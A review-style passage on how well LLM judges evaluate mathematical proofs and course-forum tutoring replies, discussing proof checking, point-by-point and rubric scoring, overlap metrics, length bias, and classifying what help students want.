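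Kong and colleagues compared how well models proved theorems with how well they judged proofs of the same doctoral-level problems. Better provers tended to reject more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Proving ability correlated only weakly (0.21) with a combined measure of both, so the gap between solving and judging that Chernyshev and colleagues found also appears with proofs.

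Training on experts' judgements helped more. Kong and colleagues started with a model that could prove only 27% of their undergraduate problems and trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 corrected proofs. The final system accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks. On 94 proofs outside its training data, the system accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones, compared with 63% and 80% for GPT-5.5. It may have been trained on other proofs of the same problems, which would make its task easier. Still, the result suggests that automated judges are limited more by too little training in applying experts' standards than by too little mathematical knowledge.

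A judge may also have trouble with mistakes like its own. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs, compared with 85% to 88% of proofs by three other models. Two of the other three judges also did worst on their own proofs. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger chatbots explain wrong answers more convincingly, which can make those answers harder to judge.

In 2025, GPT-5 was close to human accuracy on pass/fail grading of competition proofs, but in 2026 GPT-5.5 still made many mistakes on the harder university proofs. The GPT-6 models may do better, but near-perfect accuracy in checking individual claims is not enough to show that they do.

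### Questions with many good answers

Suppose an instructor explains why a differentiable function is continuous by writing f(x) − f(a) as the difference quotient times (x − a). As x tends to a, the quotient tends to f′(a) and the other factor tends to 0, so f(x) tends to f(a). In the chatbot's answer, the function near a is its tangent line plus an error much smaller than x − a. Both the error and the line's change in height tend to 0, so f(x) again tends to f(a). The two explanations are equally good, but a judge that checks for the instructor's main points will not find the difference quotient or the product of limits in the chatbot's answer.

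Mahinpei and colleagues found that their judge sometimes gave a student a lower rubric level because the student's approach differed from the instructor's solution. Similarity to the reference can also cause a false pass. Ma and colleagues' best grader sometimes gave high scores to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but whose central claims were false.

Adding more reference answers reduces false alarms for the approaches the instructor thought of. In one of Ma and colleagues' problems, the reference solution proves a step about polynomials in two ways, with Rolle's theorem and with Descartes' rule of signs, and the marking scheme gives 2 points for either. If a student or chatbot gave a third proof, the judge would still have to recognise it as valid.

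Criteria written for the question can cover approaches that nobody has anticipated. For the question about continuity, they might require the answer to use the fact that the derivative is finite, to conclude that f(x) tends to f(a), and to avoid claiming that every continuous function is differentiable. Both explanations above meet these criteria, as would many others, and the judge wouldn't need to compare their wording with anything.

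The best available evidence for such criteria is indirect, because it comes from olympiad proofs. All six judges that Ma and colleagues tested made smaller errors with only a marking scheme than with only a reference solution. Adding the reference solution to the scheme increased the average error for five of the six, though usually only slightly. This may be because the solution drew the judges' attention back to one method.

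A judge's accuracy also depends on how strictly it is told to apply the criteria. The strongest judge in that study, o3, was more accurate when it could give credit for valid alternatives than when it had to follow the marking scheme literally. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were more accurate when they followed the scheme literally, because they gave too much credit when they had more freedom. A course with a weaker judge may therefore have to choose between marking down valid but unusual answers and passing bad ones.

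Writing criteria for each question takes time, but a model can produce a first draft. In a study by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted marking schemes, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The rest could have led a judge to make the same mistake on every answer to a question, so an instructor should read the criteria before using them.

Criteria can also help with an ambiguous question if they list its possible readings. For "Is 1/x continuous?", they could allow "yes, at every point of its domain", a reply that explains both conventions, or one that asks the student which function and interval the exercise uses. Without such a list, a judge may not notice that the question is ambiguous.

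Models can misread even carefully worded problems. In Kong and colleagues' test, 44% of GPT-5.5's failures to prove a theorem came from misinterpreting the problem or pursuing the wrong goal. One judge prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes an instruction to reject a proof of something other than what was asked, which would also be useful on a forum.

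## Can an evaluator tell whether something is missing?

A proof that omits a case is incomplete for any reader, but whether a forum reply is complete depends on what the student needed to know. Automated evaluators usually judge completeness by comparing the reply with a list of points that a good reply should make.

### Scoring point by point

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2003 evaluation of question-answering systems. Human assessors listed the facts that a good answer should contain, marked some as vital, and checked each system's answer for each fact. A language model can now do all of this. It splits a reference answer into separate points, looks for each point in the reply, and adds up a score. The prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) uses the simplest formula, the number of points covered divided by the number in the reference. A paraphrased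 point counts as covered, and extra correct material does not lower the score.

Suppose a student evaluates the integral of 2x·e^(x²) from 0 to 2 with the substitution u = x², gets e² − 1, and asks why the answer sheet has e⁴ − 1. The instructor's reference answer makes four points:

1. The substitution is right.
2. The limits have to change with the variable. When x runs from 0 to 2, u runs from 0 to 4.
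3. The antiderivative of e^u is e^u, so the integration is right too.
4. Differentiating an antiderivative is a good way to check it.

Only the second point explains the student's mistake. Reply B makes only that point, while Reply A makes the other three and leaves the student as confused as before.

| Scoring rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| All points weigh the same | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
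| The essential point weighs 3, the others 1 | 3/6 = 50% | 3/6 = 50% |
| A reply must make the essential point | Fail | Pass |

The weights in the second row come from *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gives critical points a weight of 3, moderate ones 2 and minor ones 1. A reply earns full credit for covering a point and half credit for covering it partly, and the score is the weighted sum of these credits divided by the total weight. In this example, tripling the weight of the essential point only produces a tie. Requiring the essential point works better than giving it more weight. The scale in *EmbGen* (2026) rates an answer as weak if an important element is missing, and the judge uses the question to decide which parts of the reference are required.

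Equal weights also make the score depend on how the model splits the reference. If the model divides the second point into "the limits change" and "the new limits are 0 and 4", reply A's score drops from 75% to 60%, even though the reply is the same.

Weighting made little difference on average in Yu and colleagues' own test, although they present the weights as necessary. On three sets of long answers, switching to equal weights changed the rank correlation with a quality ranking from 0.545 to 0.540, from 0.582 to 0.592, and from 0.338 to 0.333. This may be because answers that cover the essential points usually cover many of the others. GPT-4o produced both the scores and the quality rankings, so the test provides little evidence about agreement with people. A course that decides about one reply at a time still has to catch replies like A, even if they are rare.

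### Answers to programming questions

Van Mullem and colleagues scored coverage from 0 to 5, using questions from an introductory Python course. Students had asked 1,140 questions on the course's online platform in one semester. The researchers drew 200 at random and removed 30, mostly because they contained personal information or lacked context. One expert wrote reference answers to the other 170.

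To validate the judge, an expert scored 100 chatbot answers on the same scale. Half came from a chatbot with no length limit and tended to ramble, while the other half came from one limited to about 100 words and tended to leave things out. Averaged over three runs, the judge matched the expert's score exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in 91.66%. Two raters scoring at random on this six-level scale would be within one point of each other only 44% of the time, so the 91.66% figure is more informative than it would be on a three-level scale. Linearly weighted kappa was 0.655.

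These figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because the researchers had used the same 100 answers to refine the judge's prompt. There is also no second expert's score to compare them with. The paper shows the judge's errors in a heatmap but doesn't state whether the judge more often scored too high or too low. The direction of the errors matters most around the pass mark of 3, and the paper doesn't report how often the judge's and the expert's scores were on different sides of it.

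Van Mullem and colleagues then used the judge to score the replies that the course's educators had given during the semester. These averaged 2.925, and 87 of the 134 (65%) reached 3. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.335, and 82% of its replies reached 3. The researchers conclude that models can surpass the typical reply of an educator who is short of time.

However, the comparison favours the models. The researchers had developed the chatbot's prompt by testing many versions on these questions with this judge, while the educators had never seen the judge's criteria. The models also answered all 170 questions, including 36 that no educator had answered, often because the student had already solved the problem.

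The approach should carry over to mathematics best when a student asks what is wrong with their work, because the answer often has one or two core points, such as the limits in the integral. However, the programming expert could check a reference by applying the suggested fix to the student's code, and a calculus instructor has no comparable test of whether an explanation contains everything a student needs.

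The 55% and 91.66% figures apply only to one judge and one scale. That scale also penalises extra material, so the figures don't measure completeness alone. In the EPFL course, completeness had its own scale, but the judge's scores still often differed from the instructors' by a point.

### References that leave things out

The educators' low scores are a reason not to use ordinary forum replies as references. Instructors write short replies that leave out much of what they would accept, or even want, in a longer answer. About a third of the educators' replies in the Python course fell short of the expert's standard, at least according to the judge.

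When a reference answer is short, the evaluator's errors depend on how it treats extra material. For example, the EPFL instructor's one-sentence reply about b_n/a_n doesn't mention an infinite limit. A chatbot that only repeated this sentence would score 100% under the *WinSyn* formula, while one that added the infinite limit could lose a point for it under Van Mullem and colleagues' scale.

Instructors can avoid both errors by writing references specifically for evaluation, as the programming expert did, but this takes time. They could also pool points from several sources. In the evaluations that Pradeep and colleagues describe, the points come from many relevant documents instead of one answer. A course could similarly combine its lecture notes with several instructors' replies. Someone would then have to mark which points are required, because no sensible reply would cover them all.

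### Hints are incomplete on purpose

If the student with the integral had asked for a hint, a good reply might have been "What is u when x = 2?" Point-by-point scoring would give this reply little or no credit because it states none of the four points in the reference, yet it is a complete hint if it makes the student look at the limits. An evaluator needs the purpose of a reply to score its completeness, and that purpose is often hard to infer from the student's question.

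*MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds the tutoring purpose into its reference answers. Its 770 problems come from mathematics teaching videos, and each is set at a step where students often get stuck. The reference answer covers only that step: the observation the student needs, the operation that follows from it, and how to carry it out. A separate criterion fails any reply that goes beyond that step.

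On 66 of these problems, human experts stayed within the step 97% of the time. GPT-4o did so 29% of the time, and its study mode, a setting for learners, 11%. On the full set, GPT-5 stayed within the step 36% of the time, even though it identified the key observation in 76% of cases. Newer models may stay within the step more often, but a reply that gives the full solution would still do well on a checklist for a full solution when it should fail on a checklist for a hint.

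For the integral, a checklist for a hint could require the reply to point the student to the limits without stating the new limits or the final answer. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) similarly gives each of its 1,490 tutoring samples, some of which call for hints, its own criteria. Scale AI, which produced the benchmark, had experts write an ideal tutoring response before writing the criteria.

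### Do checklists for each question help?

In Yang and colleagues' study, scores from a judge with criteria for each problem correlated with experts' scores at 0.725, compared with 0.625 for a standard LLM judge and 0.386 for the best text-similarity metric. The criteria covered brevity and coherence as well as content, so the gain can't be attributed to completeness alone.

The benefit of question-specific criteria seems to depend on how many ways there are to answer the question. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) graded students' programs with general criteria and with criteria written for each exercise. On 150 solutions to algorithm exercises, the specific criteria raised the correlation with human graders from 0.562 to 0.825, and kappa from 0.156 to 0.646. These criteria listed several valid approaches. A program can, for instance, test whether two words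 are anagrams by counting letters or by sorting them. On 80 answers to an exam question that allowed fewer approaches, the correlation hardly changed (0.904 with general criteria and 0.900 with specific ones). Calculus questions that allow several explanations are more like the algorithm exercises.

Once a good list exists, an automated judge can check individual items about as consistently as people can. *PRBench* (2025), which uses professional tasks, reports a kappa of about 0.60 between the better judges and an expert, and 0.589 between two experts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open model agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 items from reasoning problems (kappa 0.76), although the annotators were two of the paper's authors.

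The remaining errors tend to be false alarms, in which the model reports a point as missing when the answer contains it. Pradeep and colleagues found that language models were stricter than human assessors about whether an answer contained a point. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports the same tendency and suggests that models and experts treat partly fulfilled criteria differently. Checking items in isolation can make this worse. When Pathak and colleagues gave the model one item at a time, it marked the exam answers an average of 11.5 points out of 35 too low, compared with about 3 points too high when it had the whole list.

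Yes-or-no items avoid some of the trouble with partial fulfilment. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between judges and people was about 20 percentage points higher when the scale had no middle level. Part of that gain comes simply from having two categories to match instead of three. An instructor can often remove the need for a middle level by writing a more precise item, such as "says that u runs from 0 to 4" instead of "explains the limits".

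The evidence is weaker for checklists written by a model. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested lists that GPT-4o wrote in six ways, using eight judges, in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They applied a list only where a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent. This significantly improved the choice between two responses in 20 of the 48 combinations of method and judge, but it never significantly improved scores for single responses, which are what a forum needs. No method of writing the lists was best throughout. Human raters also disagreed about single responses, with correlations of only 0.35 to 0.52 between their scores, which may have hidden a benefit.

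### Can a model write the checklist?

Models are much better at applying a checklist than at deciding what belongs on it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to pick the better of two responses in 1,147 pairs. The models were right 47% to 60% of the time with checklists they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with human-written ones. The paper deliberately used misleading pairs, such as ones where the worse response was longer, so accuracy on ordinary replies should be higher.

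The generated lists contained 26% to 54% of the human-written items, and more than half of the generated items matched nothing on the human lists. Generating more lists didn't help. For one judge, two randomly chosen human-written items worked better than a full generated list.

One question in the set asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written list required a reply to ask for the missing rate. The model's list required a correct calculation, so the judge rejected the reply that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. A generated list for "Is 1/x continuous?" could go wrong in the same way by requiring a plain yes or no.

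Even with a good list, a judge may just count how many items each response meets. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the judge noted that both responses failed an essential requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five items. A course can prevent this by having ordinary code, rather than the judge, apply the rule that a reply without the essential point fails.

Models write better criteria when they are shown human-written criteria for related questions. This approach gave the best results in *RubricRAG* (2026), where scores from model-written criteria correlated with scores from human-written ones at only 0.33 to 0.55. Having a model clarify the wording of criteria is less promising. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the items that several judges disagreed about most. The edits didn't measurably change the judges' agreement with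 experts, even where they increased agreement among the judges.

A reference answer makes drafting a list much easier. Zhang and colleagues' models worked from the question alone, while Yang and colleagues generated their criteria from human-written references. Experts checked all of those criteria and corrected about 13%, close to the share of marking schemes for proofs that Ma and colleagues found unreasonable. But those corrections dealt with factual errors, and a reviewer can easily overlook a point missing from both the reference and the draft. Instructors can reduce that risk by writing down the essential point before they read the model's list.

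## Can an evaluator tell whether an answer is on topic and the right length?

A checklist of what a reply should include catches omissions but not unnecessary material. Most rubrics mark a reply down on relevance both for including unnecessary material and for answering a question the student didn't ask, although these are very different faults.

Suppose a student works out a limit, gets 3, and asks whether that is right. One reply confirms the 3 and then adds two paragraphs about another method. Another explains how limits work, briefly and clearly, but never mentions the 3. A single relevance score could put both replies in the middle of the scale, even though the first only needs to be shortened while the second has to be replaced.

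### Two judgements in one score

The relevance scale that Barghorn and colleagues used in the EPFL calculus course mixes relevance with length. Its top two levels, "clear and focused" and "verbose but relevant", both describe replies that answer the question, and they differ only in how much else the reply contains. The instructors placed 115 of the 150 replies at these two levels, so for most replies they were choosing between levels based on length.

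Most of the instructors' disagreement probably also came from length. They agreed on relevance for only 62% of the shared questions, and the differences they described in interviews were about verbosity, not about what was on topic. They also agreed least on easy questions, which take one or two sentences to answer, so it should be obvious whether a reply addresses them. This evidence is weak, because there were only 15 easy questions and the paper doesn't show which rating levels the instructors disagreed about. The third level, "partially focused", also mixes excess length with irrelevance, since a tangent may be harmless extra material or a sign that the chatbot misread the question.

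### Similarity to a reference answer

Text-similarity metrics use closeness to a reference answer as a sign that a reply is on topic, but they assess neither topic nor length directly. ROUGE-1 counts the words the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Dividing the count by the length of the reference gives recall, dividing it by the length of the reply gives precision, and F1 combines the two. BLEU uses precision for sequences of up to four words. Adding words to a reply can't lower recall but usually lowers precision, so the choice of formula determines how the metric treats long replies.

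Suppose a student asks why the ratio test doesn't work for the series of 1/n². The instructor's reference answer is "The limit of the ratio is 1, and the ratio test is inconclusive when the limit is 1."

| Reply | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|
| To apply the ratio test, find the limit of the ratio. The series converges when the limit is less than 1. | 0.67 |
| Your quotient tends to 1. Some series like that converge and others diverge, so you need another test. | 0.17 |

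The first reply explains how to use a test that the student already knows doesn't work here. It scores well because it shares 13 words with the reference, mostly "the", "ratio" and "limit". The second reply answers the question but shares only "1", "and" and "test".

An embedding metric would narrow the gap, because it can match "quotient" with "ratio". It usually reports the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings, which is close to 1 when the texts are about similar things. Both replies are about the ratio test, so both would probably score high. The metric could identify a reply about exam dates as off topic, but it would have trouble distinguishing a reply that answers the question from one that only discusses the same subject.

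Embedding similarity can also raise scores for other qualities, such as correctness. In *Revolutionizing Undergraduate Learning* (2024), a course chatbot's correctness score combines factual accuracy, weighted at 0.75, with similarity to the reference, weighted at 0.25. A reply with no correct facts and a similarity of 0.9 would still get 0.225 out of 1.

Replacing the metric with an LLM judge doesn't help if the judge's prompt uses the same criteria. In *AI University* (2025), one judge chooses between two replies based only on whether they use the professor's key terms, order of ideas and examples. This is a reasonable test of whether a model imitates the professor, but the judge would probably prefer the wrong reply about the ratio test.

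#### Overlap scores and students' ratings

*Evaluating LLM-Based Institutional Information Chatbot Responses Using a Preliminary Human-Scored Analytic Rubric* (Lumbantoruan, Sinaga and colleagues, 2026) compared overlap metrics with people's ratings. 75 students at one Indonesian institution asked ChatGPT questions about it and rated the replies from 1 to 4. The researchers then picked 44 replies to questions on accuracy, relevance, clarity and being up to date. Where possible, they chose one reply with each score for each question. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) between the students' scores and each metric.

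| Metric | All 44 replies | The 12 replies rated for relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| SacreBLEU (a standard version of BLEU) | 0.26 | 0.12 |

A correlation of 0.39 means ROUGE-L accounts for about 15% of the variation in the students' scores. That correlation is close to the 0.386 that Yang and colleagues found for the best text-similarity metric on mathematics tutoring replies. The correlations may well be lower on ordinary replies, because the researchers chose equal numbers of good and bad ones where they could. On one of the relevance questions, 59 of the 75 students had given the top score.

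None of the four correlations for relevance is statistically significant. With 12 replies, even the 0.43 for ROUGE-1 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.2 and 0.8. The students' rubric also combined whether a reply addressed the core issue and whether it stayed focused into one relevance score, so even a metric that matched their scores perfectly would not show which of the two caused a low score.

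### Scoring length under style

Mittal, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *EduMod-LLM*, scored length as part of style, separately from relevance. They worked with a data science course of about 1,200 students at the University of California, Berkeley. Two experienced teaching assistants helped define three criteria and labelled a chatbot's replies to 180 questions from the course forum. Factuality covered accuracy, relevance covered how well the reply fitted the student's question and the course material, and style covered clarity, length and whether the reply gave away a solution. Replies about assignments were supposed to be concise, and replies about concepts more detailed.

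Several LLM judges then scored the replies using these criteria, a few worked examples and an answer written by a teaching assistant. DeepSeek-V3's scores were closest to those of the teaching assistants.

| Dimension | Scale | Same score from both assistants (20 questions) | Same score from DeepSeek-V3 and the assistants (180 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1 to 5 | 85% | Close to 90% |
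| Relevance | 1 to 5 | 80% | Over 70% |
| Style | 1 to 3 | 75% | Over 70% |

The assistants agreed more often about relevance than the EPFL instructors did, as one would expect if length had caused much of the instructors' disagreement. But Mittal and colleagues calculated these percentages after the assistants had scored the 20 questions separately, discussed them, and scored them again. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the ranking of the three dimensions could easily be due to chance.

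The judge's figures are also hard to interpret, because it gave nearly every reply full marks. When it scored eight chatbots on 1,000 questions, each averaged about 4.9 out of 5 or higher for relevance, so roughly nine in ten replies, or more, got a 5. If the assistants were equally generous, an evaluator that always gave a 5 would match them about as often as the judge did. The paper reports neither kappa nor the spread of the assistants' scores. The prompt probably made the judge more lenient, since it included instructions to be "a kind grader" and to choose the higher score when in doubt.

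The style scores don't help find replies that are too long. Replies by the best chatbot averaged 2.999 out of 3, so the judge took off about one point in total across 1,000 replies. Yet Mittal and colleagues list shortening among the edits teaching assistants tend to make. In an example they wrote, a student can't load a data file because of an error on line 47. The chatbot suggests checking the encoding, delimiters, memory and disk space, among other things. The teaching assistant cuts five sentences to two, which name the likely cause and one thing to try.

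Another of their examples shows that the first part of relevance can require knowledge of the course. A student can't submit a notebook because the button doesn't work, and the chatbot recommends steps such as refreshing the browser and clearing the cache. This advice addresses the problem, but the assistant replaces it with a fix specific to the course's grading system. A judge without the course's documents might well give the chatbot's reply full marks. Checking that the documents support a reply, as JAMN Bot's groundedness score did, is not enough either, because a well-supported reply may still answer a different question.

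### When judges prefer longer answers

An LLM judge has a length bias if it rates longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured this with 50 pairs, each made up of an answer and a padded version nearly three times as long with no new facts. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

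| Judge | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter answer in six more, which may be chance. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so a judge can recognise missing content and still reward padding. Soumik tried several remedies, including step-by-step reasoning, a rubric and judging each pair in both orders, but none reduced length bias in all the models. All five models have since been succeeded by newer ones, so a course would have to test its own judge.

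Making the answers equally long works better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four LLM judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. They then set a target of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and gave the model the difference from the target, and the model revised the summary until it fitted. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

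Some of the original 74% may not have been bias, because the study had no human ratings and the longer summaries may have been better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier work that attributed the success of longer answers mainly to the extra information in them. In tutoring, however, people don't seem to reward length for its own sake. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) found no detectable link between a reply's length and its rated quality. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), the teaching assistant who wrote the longest feedback scored below a language model, while another whose feedback was fairly short came close to the top.

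Comparing two chatbots on replies of equal length is fairer, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether a reply is too long, because it removes the difference in length that the evaluator is supposed to assess.

#### What a rubric does to length bias

Length bias may disappear when the judge has a list of what a good answer should contain. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade all the answers, mostly against official answers and marking criteria. On a typical question, longer answers scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. But one model family wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's, and both averaged about 87% of full marks. Lin concludes that longer answers to the same question scored higher because they covered more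 of the criteria. The study shows that these judges didn't reward length itself, but it can't show whether their grades were right because no human marked the answers.

Such a judge is fairer to short replies, but it can't identify overlong ones because it doesn't deduct marks for surplus material. If the rubric does penalise surplus, the bias can reverse and count against long replies. On Van Mullem and colleagues' scale, for example, a reply with unnecessary details can fall below the pass mark even if it makes all the expert's points. The risk is greatest when the reference is a hurried one-sentence answer, which may be why the judge in the calculus course was so strict on medium questions.

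Length can also affect reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether such models prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one on school mathematics problems. An older model did better when the correct answer was verbose, but some of the newest models did worse, apparently because attempts to remove length bias had gone too far.

An automated judge is most likely to overrate a long tutoring reply when it has a general instruction to reward thoroughness and no list of required points. It is most likely to underrate one when it compares the reply with a short reference and treats every addition as a fault. Course staff can test whether their own judge overrates or underrates length by padding some good replies without adding facts and checking how the scores change.

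### Scoring the two parts separately

If relevance is split into two scores, the first would be a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply answers the student's question. This score could plausibly be automated, but nobody has yet shown that it works. An LLM judge should be able to catch a reply that explains limits in general when the student asked whether 3 was the right answer. It will have more trouble when the question has two reasonable readings or the answer depends on how the course works.

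A course that already has ratings on the EPFL scale could test this with little extra work by merging "clear and focused" with "verbose but relevant" and recalculating the agreement. Merging levels can't lower percentage agreement, so kappa would be the better guide. The evaluator would also have to catch most of the off-topic replies, since one that called everything relevant would have been correct for 77% of the calculus replies.

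The second score can start with a word count, which needs no judge. A course could set a different limit for each type of question and have the chatbot shorten any reply that exceeds it. Asking for a length in the prompt is not enough. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, 7% to 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target length, depending on the model. Instructors still have to choose the limits. A 200-word reply may suit a student who is stuck but be far too long for one who only wanted confirmation.

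## Can an evaluator tell what kind of help the student wanted?

The right length and content for a reply depend on what the student wanted. To rate intent alignment, an evaluator has to infer what kind of help the student wanted and then decide whether the reply gives it. The instructors in the EPFL course agreed closely on how well replies fitted the student's request, but Barghorn and colleagues don't report how often the instructors agreed on what the request was.

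### One message, three possible requests

A message from the EPFL forum shows how a wrong guess about what the student wants makes the rating unreliable. The student asks whether it is enough to say that a series converges absolutely, so its terms tend to 0 and "if we sum them, we indeed get 0". The student then says they are "a little (a lot) lost" and asks what "calculate" means in this exercise and how to get back to the geometric series.

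Suppose the chatbot replies: "No. The terms of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … tend to 0, but their sum is 1." This is correct and shows the flaw in the student's argument. Its rating for intent alignment depends on which question the judge thinks the student really wanted answered.

| Inferred request | What the reply offers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A verdict on the argument, with a counterexample | Fully aligned |
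| Hint | The right topic, but no way to continue | Partially aligned |
| Clarification | Nothing about what "calculate" means | Misaligned |

If the student mainly wanted to know what the exercise required, a judge that inferred a request for verification would give full marks to a reply that left the student just as confused. The rating would be wrong even though the judge had correctly compared the reply with the request it inferred. An instructor might reasonably decide that the student wanted all three kinds of help, but a judge that has to choose one category can't record that.

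A wrong label does more damage if both the chatbot and the evaluator use it. On the live EPFL forum, the chatbot's prompt depended on the type of question. If the classifier labelled a request for a hint as a request for a full solution, the chatbot would write a full solution, and an evaluator that used the same label would rate it fully aligned.

### Labelling students' requests

Students often don't say what kind of help they want. *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 undergraduates who could ask a chatbot for help with three web programming tasks. The students specified both the topic and the form of help in fewer than a quarter of their questions, and specified neither in a fifth of their questions. The researchers also drew fine distinctions between similar questions, counting "What am I doing wrong" as a request to check the student's work but "Why do I have an error"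 as a request for an explanation.

For 83% of 739 questions, the best of the three models tested correctly identified whether the student had specified a form of help. When the message doesn't specify one, deciding which form the student wanted is harder.

*The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) contains nearly 17,000 messages that students in a university course on artificial intelligence sent to a chatbot. Four people developed labels for these messages and, after several rounds of work, reached a kappa of 0.910 on the broad categories. When they labelled 154 new messages without further discussion, kappa fell to 0.578. A language model's average kappa with them was 0.582, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was high. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reuses the labels and cites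 a kappa of 0.74 for the broad categories.

*When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) used another model to label the same conversations with categories closer to those of the calculus course, including conceptual questions, verification, clarification and requests for a direct answer. Human labels for 100 dialogues matched the model's 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74. But the model also labelled the style of each reply and what the student did next, and the paper doesn't report agreement separately for each type of label, so the accuracy of the intent labels alone is unknown. All three sets of labels come from computing courses, where students often paste in code or an error message. A calculus student's "I don't understand part 2" gives a classifier less information about what help the student wants.

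#### What the student meant

A model could agree perfectly with human raters about a message and still be wrong about what the student wanted. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) compares what adolescents said they wanted from a chatbot with what they then asked it. Before the session, 69.7% said they wanted it to check their understanding. But on average, a model labelled only 16.3% of each student's messages as verification, and at least half of the students had no messages with that label. These results are provisional because people are still checking the labels. The students may have changed their minds, or wanted a check without asking for one.

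The simplest remedy is to ask the student. Jin and colleagues built an add-on that appears when a question doesn't specify the topic and the form of help, and offers menus for revising it. They compared 20 students who used it with 20 who had only received training in asking for help. By the second task, 65% of the first group's questions specified both the topic and the form of help in the first draft, before any prompting, compared with 34% of the second group's.

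A course forum could offer a shorter menu with choices such as "hint", "check my work" and "full explanation". The evaluator could then use the student's choice instead of a guess. The menu should be optional, because students in an earlier trial found a similar one disruptive when it appeared with every other message. Some students will choose badly, since someone who is lost may not know whether a hint would be enough.

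### Three models, the same mistakes

A course might instead ask several models what the student wanted and trust the label when they agree. A study of a related skill suggests that this is unsafe. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had models diagnose why school students had given wrong or incomplete answers during online mathematics tutoring. The possible causes were:

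- uncertainty, as when a student says "I don't know";
- misattribution, which means using numbers or context from another problem;
- choosing the wrong operation;
- a conceptual gap, such as believing that 0 × n = n;
- a procedural slip, which means using the right method but making a mistake in carrying it out.

A sixth label was for cases where the transcript didn't contain enough evidence for a diagnosis.

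Two researchers labelled 100 excerpts independently. They disagreed on 29 and settled those by discussion, without seeing the models' labels. The models came from three companies. Each model received the full definitions, the dialogue up to the student's answer and 17 worked examples. Its final label for each excerpt was the majority label from three runs.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before discussion | 0.588 |
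| GPT-5.6 Terra and the human consensus | 0.524 |
| Claude Opus 5 and the human consensus | 0.559 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the human consensus | 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the three models and the human consensus | 0.568 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash with maximum reasoning and the human consensus | 0.594 |
| Each pair of the three main models | 0.755 to 0.781 |

The models agreed with each other much more than with the human consensus, so they shared many of their mistakes. Suppose two models each matched the consensus on 70% of excerpts and made mistakes independently. Both would be right on 49% and could give the same wrong label on at most another 9%, so they would agree on at most 58%. A kappa of about 0.77 requires agreement on more than 80% here.

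This also explains why the majority vote didn't help. Voting corrects a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that two or three share. Using a stronger model didn't help either, although Cohn and colleagues tried only one, from the company whose model had already done best.

Most of the models' shared mistakes were diagnoses of a conceptual gap, which was their most common error for every other category. This diagnosis made up 61% of their labels for procedural slips, though the sample contained only six slips. The models also withheld a diagnosis less often than the researchers, who judged that 21 excerpts contained too little evidence. Each model gave that label to only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, a student correctly worked through two steps of a division before the recording became unclear. All three models diagnosed a conceptual gap, although no final answer was audible.

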